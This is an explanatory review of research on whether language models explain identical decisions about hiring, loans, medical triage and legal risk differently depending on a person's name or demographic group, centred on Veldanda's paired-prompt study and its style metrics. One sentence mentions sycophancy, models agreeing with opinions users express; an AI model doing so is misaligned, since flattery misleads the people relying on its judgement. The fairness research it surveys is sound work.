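# Differences in the style of AI-written decision explanations across demographic groups

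## Fair decisions and fair explanations

A decision explanation is the written justification that a language model gives for a decision about a person. Organisations increasingly use language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to explain decisions such as rejecting a job application, refusing a loan or giving a hospital patient lower priority. Researchers have long studied whether these systems make different decisions about men and women, or about Black and White applicants. More recently, they have begun to study whether the systems explain the same decision differently depending on the person's demographic group.

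*Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a hiring system rejects two applicants with the same qualifications, one with a stereotypically White male name and the other with a stereotypically Black female name. The first applicant's explanation cites a lack of clear evidence of leadership in cross-functional work and recommends reconsidering the applicant once that gap is closed. The second applicant's entire explanation is "This candidate does not appear to meet the current requirements." Only the first applicant learns what to work on before applying again, but an auditor who compared only the decisions would miss this difference because both applicants were rejected.

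### Three questions about one rejection

Decision fairness concerns whether an applicant would have got a different outcome as a member of another group. The economists Bertrand and Mullainathan used the usual test in a 2004 field experiment, comparing employers' responses to résumés with names such as Emily and Lakisha. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) applies the same idea to language models, using 24,024 pairs of Black and White résumés per model. It measures the callback gap, which is the rate of "yes" answers for White candidates minus the rate for Black candidates.

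*Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) defines faithfulness as the degree to which an explanation accurately reflects the model's internal workings. A courteous and detailed explanation can be unfaithful. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) looked for influences on hiring decisions that the models' stated reasoning left out, and found a small gender effect, about 3 to 5%, in five of seven models, in favour of women each time. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) measures the mismatch between explanation and decision. Its method changes one detail of a question, such as the genders of the two people in it, and compares how much the model's answer changes with the influence that the model's explanation implies for that detail.

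Explanation fairness is whether people in different groups get equally good explanations of the same decision. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of more than 300 publications, propose a formal version of it. In slightly simplified notation:

P(E ∈ S | X = x, A = a) = P(E ∈ S | X = x, A = b)

Here, E is the explanation, X is the facts that matter to the decision, A is the protected attribute (such as race), and S is any set of possible explanations. Two people with the same relevant facts should be equally likely to receive any given kind of explanation, whichever group they belong to. Because the condition concerns probabilities, a model that words its answers in several ways can satisfy it, provided that the mix of wordings is the same for both groups.

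Decisions can be equal across groups and explanations true even when the explanations are less useful to one group. In an invented example, a bank receives 100 applications from group A and 100 from group B, and the records match one for one. It refuses the same 40 records in each group, so the decision gap is zero. In group A, the bank names the obstacle in 36 of the 40 refusal letters, for instance a repayment period that is too long. In group B, it names the obstacle in 12 letters and writes in the other 28 only that the application fell short of the criteria. If every named obstacle is the real one, no letter is false. Still, 90% of the rejected applicants in group A learn what to change, compared with 30% in group B.

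Wrong decisions can also do unequal harm when their explanations differ. Dhaini and colleagues imagine a man and a woman with identical symptoms and the same mistaken diagnosis. The explanation of the woman's diagnosis exposes the error and her doctor catches it, but the explanation of the man's highlights plausible symptom words, so his doctor trusts the diagnosis.

Veldanda isolates explanation fairness by stating the outcome in the prompt and asking the model only to justify it. Because the model did not make the decision, it has no reasoning of its own for the explanation to reflect faithfully, and it can only give a plausible account of someone else's choice.

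### From imitation models to free text

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, such as "will pass the bar exam" and "will fail". Before language models wrote justifications, people often explained a classifier's decisions by fitting a much simpler model to imitate its answers, then taking the reasons from the simpler model. The simpler model's answers rarely match the classifier's perfectly, and how closely they match is called fidelity.

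In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) checked whether fidelity was the same for different groups of people. They used four datasets, covering adults' incomes, law students' bar exam results, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. They trained two classifiers on each dataset, a logistic regression and a neural network, and explained both with four methods. Two of the methods, LIME and SHAP, explain one prediction at a time. The other two, a generalised additive model and a small decision tree, imitate the classifier across the whole dataset.

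The largest gap arose when LIME explained the neural network's predictions about law students. For the worst-served racial group, the imitation was 21.4 percentage points less accurate than for students overall. Overall fidelity was above 85% for all the models, so an average would not have revealed the gap. The gap depended heavily on the classifier. With logistic regression on the same students, it was 2.0 points. SHAP showed no gaps when it used every feature of the data, but gaps appeared when the researchers limited it to fewer features, as people often do to keep an explanation readable. The worst-served group was not always the minority.

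One of their results shows nearly equal decisions with unequal explanations. A logistic regression predicted death in intensive care at rates that differed by about 1 percentage point between men and women. The decision tree that imitated it to explain its predictions was 8.1 points less faithful for one sex than for the other. That figure uses AUROC, which measures how well the tree's ranking of patients separates the regression's "yes" cases from its "no" cases. The gap was only 1.2 points on simple agreement, so its size depends a good deal on the measure used.

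The team also simulated people making decisions with the help of such explanations. In MIT News' *In bias we trust?* (2022), Krzysztof Gajos, a Harvard computer scientist outside the project, put the resulting difference in decision quality at around 1 percentage point and warned that such small differences add up over a lifetime.

Dhaini and colleagues studied the same question in language models, though they used small and older ones (four relatives of BERT, and GPT-2). They compared six explanation methods on pairs of sentences that differed only in gendered words ("she" for "he", "her" for "his"). All six showed significant gender gaps on measures of faithfulness, robustness and complexity. The gaps persisted when the researchers trained the models only on an unbiased dataset, which suggests that the explanation methods are a main source of the gaps. However, these explanations were still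 numerical, with one importance score for each word.

In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) studied how language models turn importance scores into prose, since a loan applicant can do little with a score of +0.135. They gave five language models the records of people whom a classifier had marked for an adverse decision, together with the three factors that SHAP ranked highest. In one credit case, the explanation cited a repayment period of 48 months, against an average of about 18 among approved applicants. Researchers can check these explanations against the scores. Veldanda's experiment has no classifier and therefore no scores to check against, so the evidence is the text itself.

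Prose explanations can also differ in ways that importance scores cannot. Han (2026), in *Auditing Stance Asymmetry in Generative Explanations*, points out that a model can stay polite throughout and still present one side's conduct as understandable in context and the other side's as a personal failing.

### When a different explanation is acceptable

Under Popoola and Sheppard's condition, any systematic difference between groups is a failure if the relevant facts are the same. Bairy and Schwammberger (2026) are more permissive in *Auditing Biases*. They define explanation bias and explanation unfairness separately, argue that bias might sometimes be desirable in an explanation, and object to it where it leads to unfairness. Their paper proposes how to run audits, so they support this view with arguments rather than measurements.

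Adapting to the reader's needs is the most obvious example of a bias that could be desirable. A patient who has said that English is her second language may want short sentences, while the doctor who takes over her care wants the clinical terms. Giving both the same text would treat them equally but serve one of them badly. Popoola and Sheppard acknowledge this concern under the name epistemic fairness, which they define as the equal ability of all groups to understand and act on explanations. They note that no existing metric captures it.

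Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) make a broader version of the argument in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 were based on treating groups identically. Identical treatment is sometimes an error, as when a model ignores the fact that the compulsory military draft in the United States applies only to men. A follow-up, *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026), describes equal treatment and recognising real differences as complementary ways to achieve unbiased behaviour.

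In all these cases, a law, a fact or a need the reader has stated justifies the difference. A name provides very little justification. It has no bearing on whether the applicant has led a team, and it is a poor guide to how well the applicant reads or how much detail would help. An organisation that wants to suit its readers can ask them what they need, or offer everyone a plain version and a detailed one. Names do carry some statistical information, so a defender of adaptation could argue that a reasonable guess is better than none, but a reader who gets an explanation based on a wrong guess cannot see that the model guessed. It is also hard to think of a reader whose needs the curt rejection in the opening case would meet.

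In *"One-Size-Fits-All"?*, Lucy, Blodgett and colleagues (2023) asked 491 members of the public in the United States, across five case studies, to judge suggested replies to messages and say whether the suggestions should adapt to features of the message. Participants were more willing to have a system adapt to a writer's style than to a name. Those in favour of adaptation mentioned social norms and cultural differences. Those against it feared false assumptions, and one remarked that a name's ethnic origin does not show that its bearer grew up with that background. These answers are only a rough guide to how people would view adapted explanations of decisions, because a suggested reply matters much less than a refused loan. People would probably be warier when the stakes are higher.

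A model's reaction to a name may also not be an adaptation to a group at all. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) signalled race to three models by first name, dialect, earlier conversation or outright statement. They measured how far each signal shifted the answers from those given without any signal. When the type of signal stayed the same, the shifts for Black and White users had a correlation of about 0.98. When the group stayed the same and the type of signal changed, the correlation fell to about 0.66. The shifts therefore depended more on how the prompt conveyed race than on which race it conveyed. The answers were a yes, a no or a salary figure, so longer explanations may behave differently. Still, if a model were adapting to a group's needs, its responses to different signals of that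 group should be more consistent than this.

Van den Bulck and colleagues draw a workable distinction between differences that come from the person's record, which can be legitimate, and differences that come from the group label alone, which generally are not. Their example of the first is a text that mentions a woman's strong grades. Their example of the second is a note that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes added when explaining law school rejections, saying that protected attributes such as race had played no part. It added the note for 38% of non-white applicants and 12% of white ones. Relabelling the non-white applicants as white, with the rest of the record unchanged, lowered their rate to 10%.

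The applicants who most often received the reassuring disclaimer got less explanation of their own case, even though the disclaimer looks considerate. The texts had a limit of 250 words, and those with a disclaimer covered 10.7% of the secondary factors in the applicant's record, compared with 23.6% for those without.

A difference in explanations that comes from the record can still be unfair. In 37 of 39 cases, OpenAI's small model GPT-4o mini presented an employee's one to five years of experience as a point against them, when it had counted in their favour. The model made this mistake regardless of gender, but more women than men had that length of experience. As a result, it described the most important factor correctly for 37% of women and 70% of men.

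For harder cases, Han recommends looking for the cause of a difference between two texts before judging it. Han's method is to describe each situation first with group labels, then with the roles involved in place of the labels, and then with explicit evidence for or against the explanation. For example, an employee whom colleagues keep interrupting is first described as Black or White, and then as someone whose authority colleagues accept less readily. Of 32 such sets of prompts given to GPT-5.1, 12 showed an apparent difference that became less stable when the prompts were rewritten, and 20 gave a stable reading throughout. When only the name changed, there are few innocent causes for a difference besides ordinary variation between outputs.

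### Five dimensions of style

Veldanda measures five aspects of an explanation's style. Verbosity is the length of the text and the number of distinct reasons in it. Sentiment is how positive or negative the wording is. Epistemic hedging is how much the text qualifies its claims with words such as "might" or "unclear". Lexical complexity is how difficult the text is to read and how varied its vocabulary is. Domain-term density is the share of words from a fixed list of professional terms, such as "triage" or "underwriting". Veldanda classifies domain-term density as part of lexical complexity but reports its results separately.

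The taxonomy has one further dimension, which concerns content more than style. It measures how much an explanation changes when the model has to justify the opposite decision. The taxonomy leaves out factual correctness, because checking that would have required expert annotators or known right answers. Two explanations can therefore match on every measure of style while one gives the wrong reason.

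## How paired prompts test for a group difference

A single explanation cannot reveal unequal treatment, because nobody knows what the model would have written about someone from a different group. Researchers therefore compare the explanations a model writes for a prompt pair, which is two prompts that are identical except for the demographic signal (the name or description from which a model can infer a person's group). The person's circumstances and the decision are the same in both prompts, so neither can account for a difference between the explanations.

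### Eighty templates and five models

Veldanda built the experiment from 80 templates. Each template is a short scenario with a slot for the demographic signal, and filling the slot in two ways produces a prompt pair. There are 20 templates each for hiring (rejection or shortlisting), medical triage (standard or urgent priority), credit (refusal or approval), and legal judgment (a risk classification). Every prompt includes the outcome, so the model only has to explain it.

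The templates vary five demographic attributes, or axes. Those on the intersectional axis combine attributes, such as race and gender.

| | Gender | Race | Age | Religion | Intersectional | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 7 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| Medical triage | 5 | 7 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 20 |
| Credit | 5 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 20 |
| Legal judgment | 4 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 20 |
| Total | 21 | 29 | 15 | 8 | 7 | 80 |

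The demographic axes are spread unevenly across domains, so an average for hiring covers a different mix of groups from an average for medical triage. Some combinations of axis and domain also have very few templates, and religion in medicine has only one.

Five models answered the prompts: OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS 120B, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B. Eighty templates across five models gave 400 prompt pairs and 800 explanations. Veldanda also asked each model to justify the opposite decision in the same scenario, but used those answers only to measure how much an explanation changes with the decision.

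All the models ran at temperature 0. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each word, and at 0 the model always picks the most probable one. This removes most of the random variation between repeated runs of the same prompt. But it also means that each prompt yields only one text, while Popoola and Sheppard's condition concerns the whole mix of explanations. At ordinary chatbot settings, that mix might be the same for both groups even if the model's most probable answers differ.

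Each answer was limited to 512 tokens (words or word fragments), which is roughly 380 English words. A longer explanation would have been cut off, so the measured gap in length could be smaller than the gap the model would otherwise have produced. Qwen3 can also write out its reasoning before it answers, and Veldanda removed that reasoning before scoring the explanations. If the reasoning counted towards the limit, a long stretch of it would have left little room for the explanation. Veldanda does not specify whether it counted.

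### Absolute and signed gaps

Suppose a lender refuses a loan to someone with large debts, a short credit history and little unused credit. A model explains the refusal twice, first with a name common among White Americans in the prompt and then with a name common among Black Americans. The two explanations below are invented.

> Explanation A: "The application was declined because the debt-to-income ratio is high. The credit history is also short. A lower balance could improve a future application."

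> Explanation B: "The application was declined. The applicant's credit history appears to be insufficient, and high utilization may suggest a risk of delinquency."

Utilization is the share of available credit that the applicant is using, and delinquency means falling behind on payments. Both explanations fit the applicant's file, but they differ in their wording, their stated reasons and whether they include advice.

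Veldanda turns such differences into numbers by computing a metric *m*, such as the number of words, for each explanation and comparing the results in two ways:

absolute gap = |m(A) − m(B)|

signed gap = m(B) − m(A)

The absolute gap is the size of the difference, and the signed gap also shows its direction. In the experiment, B is always the minority or non-dominant group: women, racial minorities, older people, Muslims or people in an intersectional minority. Explanation A above has 24 words and explanation B has 21, so the absolute gap is 3 words and the signed gap is −3.

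Absolute and signed gaps can lead to very different conclusions when averaged over many pairs. Suppose that in a second pair, explanation A has 40 words and explanation B has 43. The average absolute gap over the two pairs is 3 words, but the average signed gap is 0. The applicants in each pair received explanations of different lengths, but neither group's explanations were shorter on average. The absolute gap also cannot be negative, so any variation between texts raises its average, whatever the cause. Veldanda's main test for whether gaps exist uses absolute gaps, and the experiment has no noise floor (the gap between two outputs when the group has not changed) to compare them with.

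### Why the prompt contains the decision

If the models had made the decisions themselves, some pairs would have ended in a refusal for one name and an approval for the other. Approvals are naturally worded more warmly and mention obstacles less, so a difference in tone might only have reflected the different outcomes. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) note in *AgentFairBench*, a test of whether models discriminate when they make decisions, that a small change in how a model reads a file can change the decision in a borderline case. Discarding the pairs with different outcomes would therefore have removed many of the cases in which the name mattered most.

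Another advantage, according to Veldanda, is that these prompts don't express a user's opinion. Models tend to agree with opinions that users express, which is known as sycophancy. A fixed decision may also put pressure on a model to defend it, but that pressure is the same in both prompts of a pair, so it would create a gap only if the model responded to it differently for different groups.

Fixing the decision leaves out half of what a deployed system might do. A bank may ask a model both to assess an application and to write the letter. A model that rated one applicant slightly lower might then refuse that applicant more often and also describe the refusal more harshly. The experiment cannot show whether the two occur together.

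Audits of decisions do not fill this gap, because they usually don't collect explanations. Morla and colleagues had models return only a yes or no and a score, even when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, allowed only whole numbers as answers. They sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and triage, and none of their 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Morla and colleagues did find a small group difference in some hiring tests, where the highest and lowest groups differed by 1.4 to 2.7 points on a 100-point scale and White male names scored lowest. If recent models make nearly equal decisions across groups on files like these, holding the decision fixed may lose less information than it seems to. A test that collects the decision and the explanation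 together would show whether it does.

### What a name carries

A name gives a model information about more than a person's race or gender. Crabtree, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity*, asked 4,026 people in the United States about 600 full names. Respondents judged people with Hispanic names about 20 percentage points less likely to be US citizens than people with White names. They also expected people with Black or Hispanic names to have less education and lower incomes.

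Morla and colleagues found the same pattern with the 30 names in their own test. Their ten volunteers identified the intended race every time, but they also rated the Black names as lower in social status in 56% of cases, and the White names in none. They assumed the Hispanic names belonged to people born abroad in 95% of cases, so the researchers decline to interpret any result for Hispanic names as an effect of race. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), an audit of résumé screening, adds that a name can also suggest regional origin and when a family immigrated.

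Names can also signal class separately from race. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) used Chilean surnames, some of which belong mostly to wealthy families. When forced to guess, all eight models tested rated people with elite surnames as more likely to have attended prestigious schools than people with rare but non-elite surnames. But when the models scored applicants with identical records, they did not consistently favor elite surnames over common ones. A model can therefore associate a name with status without using that association in a decision. The study did not test whether the association affects the wording of explanations.

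Names also differ in ways that have little to do with what people think of them. Common names appear more often in training text, and a model's vocabulary may include *Emily* as a single token but split *Emilee* into *Emi* and *lee*. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, checked the vocabularies of 12 models. Among 7,469 relatively frequent first names, 47.2% of those associated with White Americans were a single token in at least one vocabulary, compared with 17.6% of those associated with Black Americans. The difference remained after they controlled for the names' frequency and length.

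Veldanda acknowledges that names differ in cultural background, perceived class and frequency in training text, and argues that a systematic gap matters whichever of these causes it. This is a good argument about harm, since an applicant who gets a worse explanation because her name sounds working-class is no better off than one who gets it because her name sounds Black. But the cause matters for choosing a remedy, because an instruction to disregard race might not change a reaction to class or to an unfamiliar spelling. The argument also assumes that the gap holds for the group's names in general, which a single pair of names cannot establish.

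### One pair of names for each template

Veldanda's 400 prompt pairs come from 80 templates. Suppose one pair compares Emily with Lakisha, and the explanation for Lakisha is 12 words shorter. The model may have reacted to race, or to something particular to one of the two names, in which case replacing Emily with Sarah might have shortened the text just as much. We cannot tell which from this pair alone.

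Two names from the same demographic group can produce different results, so a difference between two names need not be a difference between two groups. Nayeem and Rafiei compared 200 pairs of names. The names in each pair came from the same race and gender group and were similar in frequency and length, but one was a single token and the other was split into several. In settings that included hiring, lending and clinical assessment, they measured how strongly models favoured positive or negative adjectives, such as "excellent" and "lacking", partway through their computation. The two kinds of names gave systematically different results within all eight groups. The researchers do not claim that the splitting causes the difference, because the names may differ in other ways that they could not observe. They also measured internal probabilities rather than finished explanations.

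How much this weakens Veldanda's results depends on whether the gap is signed or absolute. If different templates use different names, quirks that point in random directions tend to cancel out in an average signed gap. The 29 race templates offer some protection this way, and the 8 religion templates offer much less. In an average absolute gap, every quirk adds to the total. Running each pair through five models does not help much either. If a name is rare in most training text, several models may react to it in the same way, and the same quirk then enters the results up to five times.

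Other audits use more names. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), which tests models on startup founders, uses three names for each combination of gender and origin and repeats every prompt 25 times. Repetition averages out chance variation in the model's answers but not the effects of a particular name, and the paper describes three names as few. Vohra and Ravikiran presented each application under 40 full names, five for each combination of race and gender. With such data, a researcher can compare two Black women's names with each other as well as with White women's names, and check whether a result depends on any one name. Vohra and Ravikiran still warn that five names limit what they can conclude about individual names. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) uses 20 male and 20 female names for each of five ethnic groups.

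Testing more names would show whether a gap extends beyond one pair, which it must do to count as a group difference. The extra names would not separate race from class, because all the names on a list can share the same class associations.

### Signalling age and religion

Name substitution works better for gender and race than for age. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) tested whether small models infer age from first names. They asked the models which of two names better fitted a sentence, such as one about a 45th birthday, using names popular in the United States in the 1980s and the 2010s. The decade of a name did influence the models' choices, as did its gender and popularity. But the models had to choose between generations about 30 years apart, and the sentence often contained a strong clue about age. People born in the 2010s are also too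 young to apply for most loans and jobs. Among adult applicants, a first name alone is weak evidence of whether someone is 35 or 60.

Veldanda describes the method as name substitution but does not explain how the 15 age templates signalled age. The templates draw on three earlier bias benchmarks, including Parrish, Chen and colleagues' *BBQ* (2021), a set of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes. They signal age with phrases such as "72-year-old" or "grandfather", and religion with labels such as "Muslim". Parrish and colleagues use personal names only for gender and race, and call names "a highly imperfect proxy". Morla and colleagues left age out of their benchmark because it would have to appear in the text of the profile, which they consider a different kind of manipulation.

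If Veldanda's prompts state ages, some differences between explanations could be correct. Five of the age templates concern medical triage, and the same chest pain can require a different clinical explanation at 78 than at 28. Medical differences between the patients would then account for part of any gap in technical vocabulary.

For religion, Veldanda refers once to "Muslim-named individuals", which suggests the prompts used names. A name such as Mohammed also suggests ethnicity and perhaps foreign birth, so a gap between results for Muslim and Christian names could reflect any of the three. Stating the person's religion directly would avoid that confusion, but it would also make religion much more conspicuous in the prompt.

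The uncertainty also affects comparisons between axes. Parrish and colleagues found that two of the models they tested relied on gender stereotypes more often when choosing between names such as Robert than between words such as "man". If Veldanda's race templates use names and the age templates use stated ages, a larger gap on one axis might come from the type of signal.

### Different signals for the same group

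Tonneau and colleagues also used their comparison of names, dialect, earlier conversation and outright statements to test how far the choice of signal can change an audit's conclusion. Their 14.8 million prompts were requests for advice about health care, salaries or the law that signalled the user's race or gender. In eight of the nine combinations of three models and three kinds of advice, at least two signals of race led to opposite conclusions about which group got the more favourable answers, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. The same was true for gender in eight of the nine. In 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender, an auditor who relied on one signal would have reached the opposite conclusion from the one most signals supported.

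Names performed relatively well in this comparison. They rarely went against the majority for race and never did for gender, while dialect went against it in six of the nine combinations for race. Three lists of names with little overlap also changed the models' answers in almost exactly the same way. This gives some support to Veldanda's use of names. However, each list had 50 names for every combination of race and gender, and averaging over 50 names smooths out the quirks of individual names, which remain when only a single pair is compared.

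The models also often failed to register the race that a name was meant to signal. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to infer the user's race from prompts with Black first names, it answered "Black" in only 8.6 to 35.6% of cases, depending on the list of names, compared with 99.3% when the prompt stated the user's race. The four models that Morla and colleagues tested identified the intended race of every name, but those names included surnames and were shown alone, without a question about symptoms or pay. Veldanda reports no check of what race the five models inferred. If a model did not register a person's race, a gap between two explanations is more likely to come from some other property of the names.

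For measuring style, names have an advantage over dialect and earlier conversation because changing a name leaves the rest of the prompt's wording the same. Dialect and earlier conversation change the language of the prompt, and Tonneau and colleagues found that the prompt's reading level predicted the models' answers in all nine combinations. A model might well write a simpler explanation in response to a simpler prompt, whoever the applicant was.

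Real files contain more than names, though. An employer's system may read a cover letter written in the applicant's own dialect, and a hospital's system may read a transcript of what a patient told a nurse. A gap measured with names alone could grow, shrink or change direction when the model also reads such text.

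## Length and number of reasons

Veldanda measures the length of an explanation by word count and by elaboration depth, an estimate of how many distinct reasons the text contains. Someone refused a loan would mostly care about the reasons, but a program can count words far more reliably than reasons.

### Counting words

In the loan example, explanation A has 24 words and explanation B has 21 if anything between two spaces counts as a word. A program that also splits at hyphens would count "debt-to-income" as three words, which gives A 26 words and widens the gap from 3 to 5. Some language software also counts commas and full stops. These choices matter much less over a few hundred words, but because of them, counts from different studies are not exactly comparable.

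A longer explanation is not necessarily a better one, because a refusal letter can be longer either because it gives another reason for the refusal or because it repeats its thanks to the applicant. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026), which tests whether models respond differently to people of different ages, genders and nationalities, uses word count only as a control variable, meaning that it accounts for length when comparing something else.

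### Counting reasons

To estimate the number of reasons, Veldanda splits the explanation into sentences and uses all-mpnet-base-v2, a small, freely available model, to turn each sentence into a list of 768 numbers called an embedding. Sentences with similar meanings get similar embeddings, so "The applicant earns too little" and "Income is below the required level" should be close together even though they share almost no words.

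It helps to picture each embedding as an arrow. Cosine similarity measures how nearly two arrows, *u* and *v*, point in the same direction:

cosine similarity = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The top of the fraction is the dot product, which is the sum of the products of the matching numbers in the two lists. The bottom is the two arrows' lengths multiplied together. The similarity score is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. If each sentence had two numbers instead of 768, the arrows (3, 4) and (4, 3) would have a dot product of 24 and a length of 5 each, so they would score 24/25, or 0.96. The arrows (3, 4) and (5, 0) would score 15/25, or 0.60.

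Veldanda groups sentences with a similarity of at least 0.75 and defines elaboration depth as the number of groups. The first pair of arrows would therefore count as one reason and the second pair as two.

Explanation A has three sentences and explanation B has two, so A scores 3 and B scores 2 if no two sentences in either text reach a similarity of 0.75. A person would count two reasons in each. A gives the high debt ratio and the short credit history in separate sentences, then adds a piece of advice. B announces the refusal, then gives the insufficient credit history and the high use of available credit in one sentence. A is longer without giving more reasons, but it scores higher because the metric counts A's advice and B's announcement as reasons and treats B's two actual reasons as one.

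The result also depends on the threshold. The first two sentences of A both concern the applicant's finances. They would count as two reasons if their similarity were 0.74, but as one if it were 0.76, which would lower A's score to 2, the same as B's. For the applicant they are clearly two reasons, since paying off debt does not lengthen a credit history. The model might also make the opposite mistake. "The credit history is short" and "The applicant opened a first account eight months ago" describe the same obstacle, but their similarity score might be low enough for them to count as two reasons. Repeating the count at other thresholds, such as 0.65 and 0.85, would show how much a gap depends on the cut-off.

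The number of groups can also depend on the grouping procedure. Suppose the first sentence resembles the second, and the second resembles the third, but the first and third are not alike. One procedure would put all three in a single group, and another would make two.

*Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (2025) used embeddings, rather than counts, to compare feedback on student essays as whole texts. When the researchers replaced male words in the essays with female ones, the feedback changed significantly in all six models. This method can show that the content changed, but not whether either student got more feedback.

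### The average gap and the typical gap

Across Veldanda's 400 prompt pairs, the median absolute gap in length was 13.5 words, about one short sentence, and the mean was 29.9 words. For elaboration depth, the median gap was 2 reasons and the mean was 3.74.

A mean so far above the median suggests that a minority of pairs have very large gaps. If nine pairs had a gap of 13 words and a tenth had a gap of 180, for example, the median would be 13 but the mean would be 29.7. Veldanda's data may be less lopsided, but the half of the pairs with the larger gaps must have averaged at least 46 words, because the other half averaged at most 13.5 and the overall mean was 29.9. By the same reasoning, the half with the larger gaps in elaboration depth had an average gap of at least 5.5 reasons.

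Some of the extreme pairs came from Qwen3 32B, which accounts for about half of the total gap in words. It occasionally wrote fewer than ten words for one name and several detailed paragraphs for the other. Most applicants would barely notice a difference of 13 words, but a few would get a one-line dismissal where someone else got a full explanation. The share of pairs that differ by more than, say, 100 words would show how often this happens better than the mean or median does.

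The two metrics are also hard to reconcile. Dividing the mean gap in words by the mean gap in reasons gives 8 words per extra reason, which is very short for a sentence in a professional explanation. If the longer texts had simply contained additional sentences, the gap in words should have been larger. Some paired texts probably had similar lengths but different layouts, and the layout affected the sentence count.

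### Headings, repetition and cut-off text

Language models often format their answers with headings and bullet points, which sentence-splitting software handles badly. Suppose one explanation lists "High debt", "Short credit history" and "Few assets" as bullet points, and another puts all three in a sentence. The software could count three sentences in the first and one in the second, even though the content is the same and the number of words is nearly the same. A heading such as "Key factors" may also be counted as a sentence, although it gives no reason. Some software instead counts an entire list as one sentence if the items have no full stops.

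Repetition inflates word count. It can also inflate elaboration depth if a closing summary rephrases an earlier reason so freely that the similarity between the two falls below 0.75.

Boilerplate can also make an explanation appear to give more reasons. Van den Bulck and colleagues found Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclaimer about protected attributes more often in the explanations for non-white applicants. The disclaimer would add words and probably a group. An auditor using Veldanda's metrics could therefore conclude that these applicants had received more reasons, even though the explanations with the disclaimer covered fewer of the secondary factors in the applicant's record.

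Even without boilerplate, a text can lose substance while both scores stay the same. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) had four models write feedback on 600 school essays, changing only the description of the student. When the prompt identified students by race, language needs or disability, the feedback often contained more praise and less substantive criticism. Replacing a criticism with a compliment of the same length leaves the word count unchanged, and usually the number of groups too. The effects were smaller and less consistent when the researchers signalled identity by name alone.

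A length limit like Veldanda's can hide a gap in the number of reasons as well as in the number of words, because it cuts off whatever reasons came last. Researchers can check for such effects by varying the limit, as Rickman (2025) did in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*. He generated summaries of 617 older people's care records, in male and female versions, with maximum lengths of 50, 75, 100, 150 and 300 tokens and with no maximum. He then included the limit in his statistical analysis and found that the gender difference in sentiment, his outcome, did not depend significantly on it. The same design would show whether a gap in length grows when models are allowed to write more.

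### Length in other studies

Most other recent studies have found little difference in average length between groups. In the largest, *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models summarise résumés for a hiring assessment and changed only the applicant's name, using 40 first names for each of eight combinations of race and gender. In the 928,568 summaries they analysed, average length ranged from 85 tokens for Gemma to 119 for Llama. The largest difference between any two groups' averages was 0.71 tokens for Qwen and 0.23 to 0.32 for the other three models. With so many summaries, even these tiny differences were statistically significant. But the researchers asked for exactly four sentences, which left the models little room to vary the length between applicants.

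In *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation*, Mao, Glenn and colleagues (2026) tested a task closer to free writing. They gave ChatGPT-5.0 30 pairs of prompts about applicants for training posts in orthopaedic surgery, named Eric in one prompt and Hannah in the other. The letters averaged 304.6 words for men and 309.9 for women, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.364). The result was similar when every applicant was called Alex and only the pronouns changed. With 30 pairs, the study could reliably have detected only an average difference of roughly 17 words or more, which is about how much longer Veldanda's explanations were for women than for men.

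These figures also show that paired letters can differ considerably in length without a detectable difference between the groups. The p-value implies that the differences within pairs had a standard deviation of about 32 words. If they roughly follow a bell curve, the average absolute difference was about 25 words, not far from Veldanda's 29.9. The causes may differ, since ChatGPT's random word choice probably explains much of the variation in the letters, and Veldanda's temperature setting of 0 should have removed most of that randomness. Still, an average absolute gap of 25 or 30 words between paired texts is weak evidence that either group tends to get longer ones.

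Two further studies point the same way:

- Hanna, Wakene and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Racial and Ethnic Bias in Text Generation by Large Language Models*, had four models write discharge instructions for 100 hospital encounters of patients with HIV, each under four race or ethnicity labels. They found no significant difference in length, though they caution that 100 encounters may be too few to reveal subtle differences.
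- Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, asked seven models to answer test questions and explain their answers. The explanations were about equally long whether the question was in African American English or Standard American English, although they differed in reading difficulty.

Texts can also differ by group in ways that word counts don't measure. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, had language models write German résumés from 30 real applicant profiles under 40 German and Turkish names. After the researchers removed the names and neutralised gendered nouns, a simple classifier could still reliably tell from the remaining words whether the name had been male or female, but the traces of ethnicity were much weaker.

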